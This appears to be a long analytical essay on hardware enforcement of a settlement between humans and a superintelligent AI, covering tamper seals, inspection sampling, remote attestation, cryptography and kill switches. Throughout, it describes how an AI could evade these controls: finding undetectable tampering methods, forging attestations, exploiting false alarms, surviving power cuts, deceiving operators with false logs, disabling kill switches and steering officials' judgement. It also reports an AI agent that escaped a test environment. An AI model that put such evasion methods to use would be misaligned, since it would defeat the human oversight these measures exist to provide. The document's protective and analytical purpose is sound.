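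These figures show how much depends on the inspector, though they are 20 years old and do not show that someone could open a level 4 module in a minute. Johnston reports that about 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, often a better inspection procedure rather than a better seal. But inspectors had to know a seal's weaknesses and look for the most likely attacks, and few organisations would pay for the training. Electronic seals could make matters worse, because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged. In another test, 72 tamper-detection experts did no better than chance at picking out food and drug packages that an undergraduate had opened and reclosed.

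Johnston proposes that a seal store proof that nobody has opened it, instead of proof that somebody has. The seal receives a secret code when it is installed and erases the code as soon as it detects an intrusion. An inspector who finds the right code knows that the seal detected nothing. An intruder has no alarm to hide and only one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing a four-byte code. A chip whose enclosure erases its signing key works the same way, because the chip's continued ability to sign is evidence that it is intact. Neither method helps if the intruder gets in without triggering the sensor.

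### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors could not examine every chip in a large data centre closely, so they would take a sample. Suppose someone has tampered with a share f of the chips, and a close inspection of an affected chip reveals the tampering with probability q. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip then reveals tampering with probability qf. If inspectors check m chips and the results are independent, the chance that they find at least one case is 1 − (1 − qf)^m.

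With 1 per cent of the chips affected, a detection rate of 90 per cent and a sample of 300, this gives 1 − 0.991³⁰⁰, or about 93 per cent. Inspectors therefore do not need to check most of the chips to deter large-scale cheating, as long as they can recognise tampering when they see it. If the adversary understands the inspection better than the inspectors do, q falls:

| Detection rate per affected chip (q) | Chance of finding any tampering in 300 chips | Sample needed for a 93 per cent chance |
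|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 93 per cent | 300 |
| 50 per cent | 78 per cent | about 540 |
| 10 per cent | 26 per cent | about 2,700 |
| 1 per cent | 3 per cent | about 27,000 |

Even this table is too optimistic if the inspectors share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI has found a method of tampering that no inspector can see, and otherwise q is 90 per cent. The average detection rate is then 45 per cent, and the formula gives a 74 per cent chance of success with 300 chips. The true chance is 47 per cent, and no sample size could raise it above 50 per cent. A superintelligence could look for such a method by practising on copies of the enclosure until its own best inspection found nothing.

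Sampling is also weak when the attacker needs only a few chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a prohibited training project would require many compromised devices, but stealing a powerful model might require just one. If one chip in 100,000 has been tampered with, inspectors who sample 300 chips and detect tampering 90 per cent of the time have less than a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. The same report proposes intensive tests, including imaging, on one in every 1,000 new devices. If 1,000 new devices were compromised, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them, but only a 9.5 per cent chance of discovering the tampering if the tests caught one compromised device in ten.

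### The case for tamper evidence

Ansari still recommends tamper evidence, because governance hardware does not have to be impossible to open. For companies and non-state groups, it only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. A state could open some chips but not thousands, and the work would leave evidence for inspectors to find. Ansari is more worried that a state would compromise the supply chain, which would affect a whole production run at once.

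Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, and uses remote surveillance and satellite images. It cannot shut down a reactor remotely, and it works with the consent of the states it inspects. Its findings matter because other states can respond to them. Producing findings that others can act on is a sensible standard for agreements between states, and it is much easier than making a chip that nobody can ever open.

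*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, part of the flexHEG series, supports a similar conclusion with a simple model of two rival blocs. Each bloc can keep an AI agreement or secretly break it. If the other side discovers a breach, it abandons the agreement too, and both race for dominance. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning the race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe that harms both sides is worth 0. If D is the chance of catastrophe and P is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins the race if there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth W(1 − D)P on average. The agreement is stable when this is less than 1.

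The report assumes that W, the value of winning, is at most 1.5 and D is at least 10 per cent. Cheating is then worthwhile only if P is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent, which the report rounds to 75. Fast detection keeps P close to 50 per cent because the other side can resume the race before the cheater has much of a lead. But if W is 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

### When one side outgrows the other

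Detection lowers P only if the side that discovers the cheating can still catch up. Suppose a superintelligence would win 95 per cent of the time even if humans noticed its tampering immediately. Even with better seals, cheating would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 1.28, which is more than the 1 the superintelligence would get by keeping the agreement.

D and W are also likely to differ. D includes the catastrophe of humans losing control of AI, which the AI might regard as a victory. W depends on what the AI already has. If the settlement gives it a quarter of all resources and it values resources in proportion to their quantity, winning everything is worth four times as much as its current share. Even with D at 10 per cent, the AI would do better by cheating once P was above 28 per cent.

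Humans could offer the AI a larger share as it grew stronger, and the report considers similar concessions to a leading state. But if the AI became certain to win any race that avoided a catastrophe, its share would have to grow until it had almost everything, unless it gained little from extra resources. For example, if winning were worth only 1.05 to it and the chance of a catastrophe for both sides were 10 per cent, it would keep the agreement even then. The agreement might well last in that case, but because of the AI's preferences rather than the enclosures.

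The report also concedes that agreements based only on verification would become unstable if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within hours, though in 2025 it did not consider this particularly plausible. A superintelligence is the party most likely to make it plausible, and inspections every few months would then come far too late.

For these reasons, a settlement with a superintelligence needs enclosures that respond to tampering by themselves. Nobody then has to punish the attacker, but the penalty is small, since an attacker who fails loses only the chip. An AI with chips to spare could keep trying methods until one worked. If later attacks were then much cheaper than the first, as they were with seals, the enclosures would have delayed the AI but not constrained it.

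### False alarms and deliberate triggering

An automatic response can also destroy chips that nobody has attacked. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a very low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 had one false alarm per century on average, operators would face about 1,000 a year. If one enclosure surrounded a rack of 72 chips, each false alarm could disable all 72.

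Some false alarms are unavoidable. Johnston and colleagues say that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering, so a cautious design must treat both as an attack. Less sensitive sensors would raise fewer false alarms but could miss more real attacks. An adversary might exploit this tradeoff by causing false alarms until frustrated operators asked for less sensitive enclosures.

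Frequent false alarms also make failed attacks harder to notice. If 1,000 chips a year disable themselves for innocent reasons, 20 more that did so during failed attacks would not stand out. Inspectors would have to examine every disabled chip, and the AI could plausibly blame heat or an old battery.

In a two-sided settlement, deliberate triggering may be a more serious problem than accidental triggering. The separate tamper response that Petrie and colleagues propose protects chips against a remote hacker, but not against someone in the building, who can set off an enclosure by trying to open it. If humans housed the AI's share of the chips, they could destroy those chips even if every device worked as designed. An AI that controlled the machines in a data centre could do the same to chips reserved for humans.

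The two sides could reduce this danger by using enclosures that erase keys but leave the circuits undamaged. After a joint inspection, they could install new keys and return the chips to service. But whoever had the authority to install those keys could also approve an altered chip or refuse to restore an intact one.

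## Remote attestation and the cryptography behind it

If an enclosure erases a chip's signing key when someone breaks in, a distant party can test the chip by asking it to sign something. Remote attestation builds on this test by including in the signed reply a list of the software the chip loaded at startup, so one inspector could check thousands of governors a day without visiting them.

### One exchange from start to finish

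The exchange depends on a private key that the manufacturer puts in the chip before it goes on sale, usually in tiny fuses that nobody can rewrite. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.

When the chip starts up, it first runs a small program fixed in its circuitry. Before handing control to the next layer of software, this program computes that layer's fingerprint, called a measurement, and adds it to a protected register. Each layer then does the same for the one above it. If R is the register's value and m is the new measurement, the register changes to H(R, m), where H is the fingerprint function. Software can add to the register but cannot return it to an earlier value, so a malicious layer cannot remove the record of its own loading. On an H100, the measurements cover the chip's start-up code, firmware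 and security mode, according to *PAL*M* (2026).

The verifier sends a fresh random nonce. Without one, an owner could record a good reply, change the software and replay it. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns the result with its certificate.

The verifier checks that the manufacturer signed the certificate and has not revoked it, that the public key in the certificate verifies the reply's signature, and that the reply contains the nonce it just sent. It then compares the measurements with reference values for the approved software. NVIDIA runs a service that makes this comparison for its own chips and returns a pass or a fail. If the parties to a settlement relied on that service, whoever controlled it could pass a bad chip, so they would do better to keep their own copies of the certificates and reference values.

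Attestation only reports on a chip, but a party can attach consequences to the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, the AI chip releases a session's keys only after the checks succeed. Humans and an AI could likewise withhold a licence or a decryption key from any chip that failed its checks.

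### What a valid reply shows

By itself, a valid reply shows only that someone with the certified private key signed these measurements after the verifier chose the nonce. If the key has never left the chip and the chip's circuits match their design, the reply also shows that a genuine chip of that model started up with the approved software.

Attestation proves which code the chip loaded but not that the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system. It also reveals little about what happened after start-up. If an AI running on the chip exploits a firmware flaw an hour later, the measurements stay the same.

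Attestation also cannot count chips that do not respond. A verifier that receives valid replies from 100,000 different keys learns nothing about how many other chips exist. Attestation is therefore evidence that the responding chips are intact, but only weak evidence that all chips are covered.

Remote attestation can still catch frauds that a visiting inspector would miss. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. A replica has no certified key, so it could not have answered an attestation challenge.

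### Checking location by signal delay

An ordinary attestation reply doesn't prove where the chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. The verifier can get some evidence of the chip's location by sending the nonce from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, and measuring how long the signed reply takes to return.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply after time t, the chip can be no farther away than ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point.

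An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Slow networks therefore enlarge the circle in which the chip could be, but never make a distant chip appear close. Several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. A verifier could also assume the signal went through ordinary optical fibre, where light travels about a third more slowly, and shrink the radius to 1,000 kilometres. But that assumption fails if the owner has a faster radio link.

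Physics limits how far away the device that signs the reply can be, but this locates a particular chip only if its signing key has stayed secret. If a thief has copied the key to a computer beside the landmark server, the reply will arrive promptly even though the chip is on another continent.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and unintrusive for export controls, though it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It is also cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that it would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, a year.

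Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. TRT World reported before its release that it combines attestation with measurements of signal delays to Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It then covered more than 100,000 chips. TechSpot notes that the software can monitor the chips but not switch them off.

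The US Chip Security Act would make such checks mandatory by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the act in early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

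Export controls may only require knowing which country a chip is in, but a settlement would require knowing that it is in an agreed building, where inspectors can reach it. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a landmark inside the building could place a chip within 150 metres if the reply took one microsecond. Computing a signature takes much longer, and every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the radius. The chip would therefore have to reply with secret bits prepared in advance and compute any signature afterwards.

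### Stealing the key for under $1,000

Cloud companies already rely on attestation for confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the cloud company cannot read it. The customer uses attestation to check that the protection is on before sending anything. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these systems.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing less than 50 euros to get into the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors without leaving a trace. WireTap extracted a signing key from an older Intel system and produced forged attestations that passed Intel's standard checks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer in the field, the WireTap attack costs less than $1,000 and takes under 45 minutes.

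The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), extended this to current servers. It took about 15 minutes and again cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000. The researchers extracted signing keys from a fully updated Intel machine with Intel's highest trust rating. They could then use the keys to vouch for software that had no protection at all.

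Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected jobs. They presented another computer's Nvidia report as their own, so they did not need to break the AI chip. *C8s* (2026) explains that an Nvidia chip in confidential mode must work with a suitable central processor, and that the arrangement relies on that processor's attestation. Once the processor's key leaked, the AI chip's report was no longer proof of which machine was doing the work.

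The manufacturers replied that they had never promised their products would resist such attacks. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities, although it pointed to a setting on newer processors that gives some extra protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix.

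Existing processors cannot be fully repaired, because the weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory. That circuit always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, the move away from that design came with an increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Designers of a governor on an AI chip would face the same commercial pressure to trade security for capacity.

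The makers' position is reasonable for a customer renting servers in a guarded building. AMD openly states that its system depends on whoever houses the machine not attacking it physically. In a settlement, though, one of the two parties may well house the machine, and the other would have to trust that party not to attack it.

Several proposed remedies rely on a trustworthy host. For example, users could accept only processors known to be in secure buildings, or the organisation that runs a building could sign a statement vouching for its machines. This helps a bank choose a cloud company, but it would make a settlement depend again on a guarantor that somebody could bribe, threaten or persuade.

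A better remedy is to put the signing key, and all the memory it passes through, inside a tamper-responding enclosure. That would have blocked easy access to the memory, though such enclosures cause false alarms and cooling problems. Verifiers should also accept each key for only one machine. Otherwise, an attacker could use one stolen key to fake attestations for any number of ungoverned chips.

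### What the signatures rest on

An attacker who can compute the signing key does not need physical access to steal it. AMD's attestation uses the ECDSA P-384 signature scheme. The best known general attack on it with ordinary computers takes about 2¹⁹² steps, far more than anyone could perform. But nobody has proved that a faster attack is impossible, and a sufficiently large quantum computer would break both ECDSA and RSA, another widely used scheme.

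Confidence in a cryptographic scheme comes mainly from years of failed attacks, and AI has begun to weaken that kind of evidence. HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard meant to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model did not specialize in this type of cryptography.

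The attack reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that takes less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and the attack does not affect other schemes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026.

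Doubling the length of HAWK's keys would restore the intended security, though it would remove much of the scheme's appeal. An update can make such a change in software, but not in a governor whose checking circuit is fixed in silicon, so the governor's designers would have to include a large safety margin from the start. They could also require valid signatures from several unrelated schemes, so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

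Anthropic's second result concerned AES, the standard method for encrypting data. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still completely impractical, and the full cipher is unaffected. It is more worrying that two researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident in an improvement the model found in a week.

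Anthropic told HAWK's designers what it had found, but a superintelligence trying to escape a settlement would keep such a finding secret. A signature forged with a recovered key is also indistinguishable from a genuine one, and the forgery would leave no broken seal or damaged chip for humans to find.

RSA's safety margin has also shrunk, though it was larger to begin with. Its security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that two challenge numbers, 862 and 896 bits long, have been factored. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. RSA keys in use today are usually at least 2,048 bits long. By the usual formula for the best established method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. The new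 records do not threaten those keys unless they lead to a fundamentally better method.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A more surprising result came in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. It held that for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases. The refutation shows that some method needs a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

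Deployed signature schemes do not depend on that hypothesis. Each relies on one specific problem, such as factoring, being hard at the key lengths in use. Mathematicians have known for decades that factoring takes less than exponential time, and engineers choose RSA key lengths accordingly.

An attacker could rewrite forging a signature as a 3-SAT problem, but the result would be enormous. Suppose it had a million variables and the new method needed only 2^√n steps for n variables, which is far faster than the refutation requires. Forging a signature would still take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁹² for the known attack on AMD's scheme.

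The refutation limits how secure future schemes can be. If the circuit that checks a signature grows only in proportion to the length of the key, the computation needed to forge a signature cannot grow fully exponentially with that length. This limit concerns growth as keys get ever longer and gives no attack on a key of any particular size.

Whether P equals NP is a separate question that remains open. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking a signature is quick, so a practical method for solving all such problems would break every public-key signature scheme. The refutation does not supply such a method, but it does show that a belief researchers had built on for many years can be false, and that an AI can discover this.

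### Security against unlimited computing power

Some forms of protection are unconditionally secure, meaning they do not depend on any computation being hard. Public-key signatures cannot be, because anyone can check one, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passed. Unconditional security requires that the attacker lack information that no amount of computing can supply.

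The simplest example is the one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, combine it with the message bit by bit, and never use it again. For any encrypted text, each possible message of that length corresponds to exactly one key, so an attacker who tries every key gets every possible message and cannot tell which is real.

The drawback of a one-time pad is that its key must be as long as the data it encrypts. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so encrypting that traffic for one day would use up about 260 petabytes of random key. One-time pads are practical for orders and reports but not for everything a chip computes.

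Secret sharing divides a secret so that a chosen number of people must combine their shares to recover it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and takes the remainder of each y value after dividing by 11. The shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are then 10, 2 and 5. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share fits every possible secret equally well. Larger thresholds use curves instead of lines.

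Humans and an AI could use secret sharing to split the code that reactivates a disabled chip, so that neither could reactivate it alone. Either side could still refuse to cooperate. Whoever combines the shares sees the whole code, so that step should happen inside a device that both sides have inspected.

One-time authentication codes can replace signatures between parties that already share secrets. The sender and receiver share two random numbers, a and b. To authenticate a message, represented as a number m, the sender attaches a tag, which is the remainder when am + b is divided by p, a prime larger than any message. An attacker who sees one message and its tag has one equation with two unknowns, so every possible tag for a different message remains equally likely. A forgery therefore succeeds with probability 1/p, however fast the attacker's computer is.

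The two sides can reuse the same secret number *a*, but they need a new random number *b* for each message. For messages of up to 1,000 bits, one reply a minute for ten years would use about 660 megabytes of random numbers, which would easily fit in storage beside a chip.

Because the receiver knows the same secrets as the sender, it could forge the sender's messages. A two-sided settlement can prevent this by storing two lists of secrets in each chip, one shared with the humans and one with the AI. The chip tags every reply twice, and neither side can forge the tag that the other checks. If the two sides disagreed, an outsider could not tell who was lying, but this matters less than it would in court because they have no outsider to appeal to.

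The same lists can support location checks. A landmark server sends randomly chosen positions, and the chip immediately returns the secret bits stored there. If the reply contains 40 fresh bits, someone nearer the server who did not know the list would have less than one chance in a trillion of guessing it in time. Petrie's off-switch block that uses no cryptography works on a similar principle.

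| What a guarantor needs to do | Unconditional method | What the method still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a secret until enough parties agree | Secret sharing | Too few holders to recover the secret collude or lose their shares to a thief |
| Keep orders and reports confidential | One-time pad | The key is random, secret and never reused |
| Authenticate orders and replies between fixed parties | One-time authentication codes | Both ends keep their lists secret |
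| Show that a chip is within a certain distance | Signal delay with one-time secret bits | Nobody has copied the bits out of the chip |
| Prove a chip's state to anyone who asks | None, because this needs public-key signatures | Forgery is too hard to compute |
| Stop a chip from computing | None, because this needs a physical mechanism | The mechanism works and nobody can bypass it |

These methods could carry most of the messages that a settlement between two known parties requires. They would protect the settlement from attacks based on a mathematical discovery, the kind humans would be least able to foresee or detect. The difficulties are mainly logistical, because someone has to generate truly random numbers, deliver them to every chip without copying them, and guard the matching lists for as long as the settlement lasts.

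They would not have stopped the attacks of 2025, which extracted keys from running machines without breaking the mathematics of AES or ECDSA. An AI that could open an enclosure unnoticed could read a list of random numbers as easily as a private key. It would not need to open the enclosure if it could persuade or rob the people guarding the other copy.

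## Physical kill switches

Governors and remote attestation work only if the chip behaves as its designers intended. A switch on the power cable avoids this problem, because a chip without electricity cannot compute, whatever its circuits contain. But somebody has to decide when to cut the power and find every machine that should be stopped.

### What a switch can cut

How fast a kill switch acts, and whether people can undo it, depends on what it cuts. The times below are rough estimates.

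| What the switch cuts | How soon computing stops | Can people undo it? | Does it depend on software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply to the site | Perhaps not for days, if the site has generators | Yes | Usually, because grid operators send commands by computer |
| All power to the chips, including backup | Within a second | Yes | No, if someone opens a breaker by hand |
| Cooling | Within minutes at full load, but chips may keep running slowly | Yes, unless heat damages the chips | Partly, because chips use firmware to protect themselves from heat |
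| Network links | It doesn't; only communication stops | Yes | No, if someone unplugs the cables |
| The chip itself, for example with disabling fuses | Within a second | No | Depends on the trigger |

Data centres have batteries and generators so that they can keep running when the grid connection is cut. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a line failure near Washington, after which data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds. In the summer of 2025, a substation fire in Virginia left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. An effective power switch therefore has to sit between the chips and every source of electricity, including the batteries.

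Cutting the cooling may not stop an AI. An uncooled B200 chip running at its full 1,200 watts would soon overheat, since that much power heats a kilogram of copper by about 3 °C a second. But chips normally slow down when they get too hot, and an AI could run them slowly on purpose. Cutting the network stops an AI from sending out orders or copies of itself if people cut every link, but the AI can keep computing.

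An AI can also survive a loss of power by restarting from its stored files once the power returns, as Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*. They therefore propose a switch that would erase the AI's code and data or make them inaccessible, and then keep the AI from returning to the device. A reversible shutdown would let humans correct a mistake, but they would have to guard the machines for as long as they wanted them off.

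### Switches that stop by default

An ordinary kill switch stops a machine when somebody pulls it, while a dead-man's switch, like Petrie's expiring licences, stops the machine unless permission keeps arriving. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would use both kinds, so that each device would shut out the AI if it received a broadcast kill signal or stopped receiving a regular "All-OK" signal.

An AI could defeat an ordinary kill switch by jamming the shutdown signal or killing the people who send it. A dead-man's switch shuts the AI down when it stops receiving a permission signal, so the same actions would trigger it. The AI would instead have to forge the signal or make somebody keep sending it. One-time authentication codes could make forgery practically impossible, but they would not protect the sender from threats or lies.

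A kill switch that stops a device when an expected signal fails to arrive can cause accidental shutdowns. Suppose the device expects a signal every hour and each signal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting lost. If it stops after one missed signal, it will shut down by accident almost once a year on average. If it waits for three missed signals in a row, and the losses are independent, the chance of an accidental shutdown falls to about one in 100 million a year. But the AI can then run for up to three hours after humans withdraw permission. A broken cable would block all three signals, so each site would also need several separate channels.

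### The decision behind the switch

A kill switch, like a governor's keys, is only as reliable as the people who hold it. Even with a dead-man's switch, someone must decide when to stop sending the system permission to keep running.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) treats cutting grid power as the last of six responses to an AI that has escaped control. It would be needed only if earlier steps, such as shutting down the model or the building, had failed. Those steps might fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, the AI had compromised the developer's systems, or officials did not agree in time that there was an emergency. The researchers stress that a capable AI could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. In their example, an AI agent spends weeks breaking into hundreds of organisations while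 giving its operator false logs.

Officials would also have to work out what was attacking them. This emerged as a key need in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Even well-informed officials may hesitate to use a kill switch if society relies on the machines. Suppose a shutdown would do harm C, an AI takeover would do harm L, and the shutdown would certainly prevent the takeover. Using the switch is then worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover is greater than C/L. If C is 1 per cent of L, officials should act once they think a takeover is more than 1 per cent likely. If growing dependence raises C to 30 per cent of L, they should wait until they think it is more than 30 per cent likely, and the AI can break the settlement without being shut down as long as it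 keeps their estimate below that level.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would limit this dependence by requiring every service an AI introduces to have a basic version that works without it. This would help, but people would have to keep maintaining the basic versions, and they would be under constant competitive pressure to stop.

A kill switch can cut off more users than intended. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Claude Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic could not distinguish American users from others, so it had to disable the models for everyone.

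### Shutdown powers in law

The government used an export-control order in that case because it had no law written for the purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill does not mention cutting power. Grounds for an order would include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

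*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet the bill might not have covered that incident, because it excludes structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. It also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and an AI running on its own hardware would have no such company operating it.

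Other proposals have also stalled. In September 2026, the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). In Britain, Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would let a minister close data centres and make operators install shut-off equipment and practise using it. The equipment requirement is closer to a physical switch than anything in the American bill. The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

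Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who may order a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. They conclude that American officials currently have no quick, lawful way to cut power to an escaped AI. If private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

### One site in a hundred

Suppose an AI runs at 100 independent sites and the switch at each site works 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all 100 stop is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 sites, it is about 1 in 23,000. To stop all 100 sites with 99 per cent confidence, each switch would have to work 99.99 per cent of the time.

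One site left running hardly matters if humans only want to reduce the AI's total computing power, but the shutdown may achieve very little if the AI can copy itself from that site to others. Connecting every switch to one control system that works 99 per cent of the time would raise the chance of stopping all the sites to 99 per cent, but it would also give the AI a single target.

These figures cover only the sites that humans know about. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run an escaped AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have produced it. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can move to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

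### RAND's last-resort options

Once an AI has spread around the world, stopping it would require a measure that works everywhere at once. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone, and found none of them reliable.

The most destructive kill switch is to explode nuclear warheads in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion could damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, it could induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, but a windowless metal building would weaken the field tenfold. Each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The explosions could also wreck the power grids that humans would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear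 powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate, but would not remove it from machines it already occupied. One approach is to disable the central servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and the most important cables might disrupt most traffic. Either approach would interfere with finance, public safety and industrial control systems.

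The third option is to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete it. Vermeer considers this relatively promising because these programs could use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But the idea is highly speculative, and a program capable of defeating the rogue AI might also escape human control.

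Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to individual data centres, so his findings do not count against switches at known sites. He suggests that when humans can identify the target, cutting power to the region would often be better than using a pulse. But his results mean that a settlement could not rely on a global switch if local ones failed.

### A threat in one direction

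Even a perfect kill switch controlled by humans would enforce the settlement only against the AI, as would a governor whose keys only humans hold. Humans who had promised the AI 25 per cent of all resources could later threaten to turn it off unless it accepted 5 per cent. The AI could foresee this, so it would have a reason to disable the switch even if it had intended to keep its own promises.

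Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect an AI to respond to a kill switch by trying to disable it, by moving somewhere humans cannot reach, or by acquiring the ability to destroy humanity in return. They think its easiest option would be to influence politics until humans gave up the switch voluntarily.

One proposal would give the AI less to fear by creating shelters where cooperative AIs could keep backups and survive a general shutdown. But countries would probably run these shelters, so the AI would still depend on humans keeping their promise. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would make extortion harder, though Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

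### Switches on both sides

A settlement could instead give each side a switch that can stop the other. Suppose humans have 75 per cent of all resources and the AI has 25 per cent. A side that attacked first would end up with everything if the other's switch was destroyed, and with nothing if the switch survived. If the switch survives with probability r, the attacker ends up with an average share of 1 − r. Humans therefore do better by keeping the settlement if r is above 25 per cent, but the AI does better by keeping it only if r is above 75 per cent.

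Deterring the AI takes a stronger threat than deterring the humans because the AI has the smaller share. The humans' switch would have to survive more than three-quarters of the AI's attempts to disable it, and this would become harder as the AI grew more capable. Fear could also make both sides attack if each expected the other to strike soon and thought that the first to strike would probably win.

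Dead-man's switches could make a mutual threat more stable. Every large computer, whether it served humans or the AI, would run only while it received permission from both sides. A side that destroyed the other would lose its own computers too. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want a similar guarantee that the AI would not survive the destruction of humanity.

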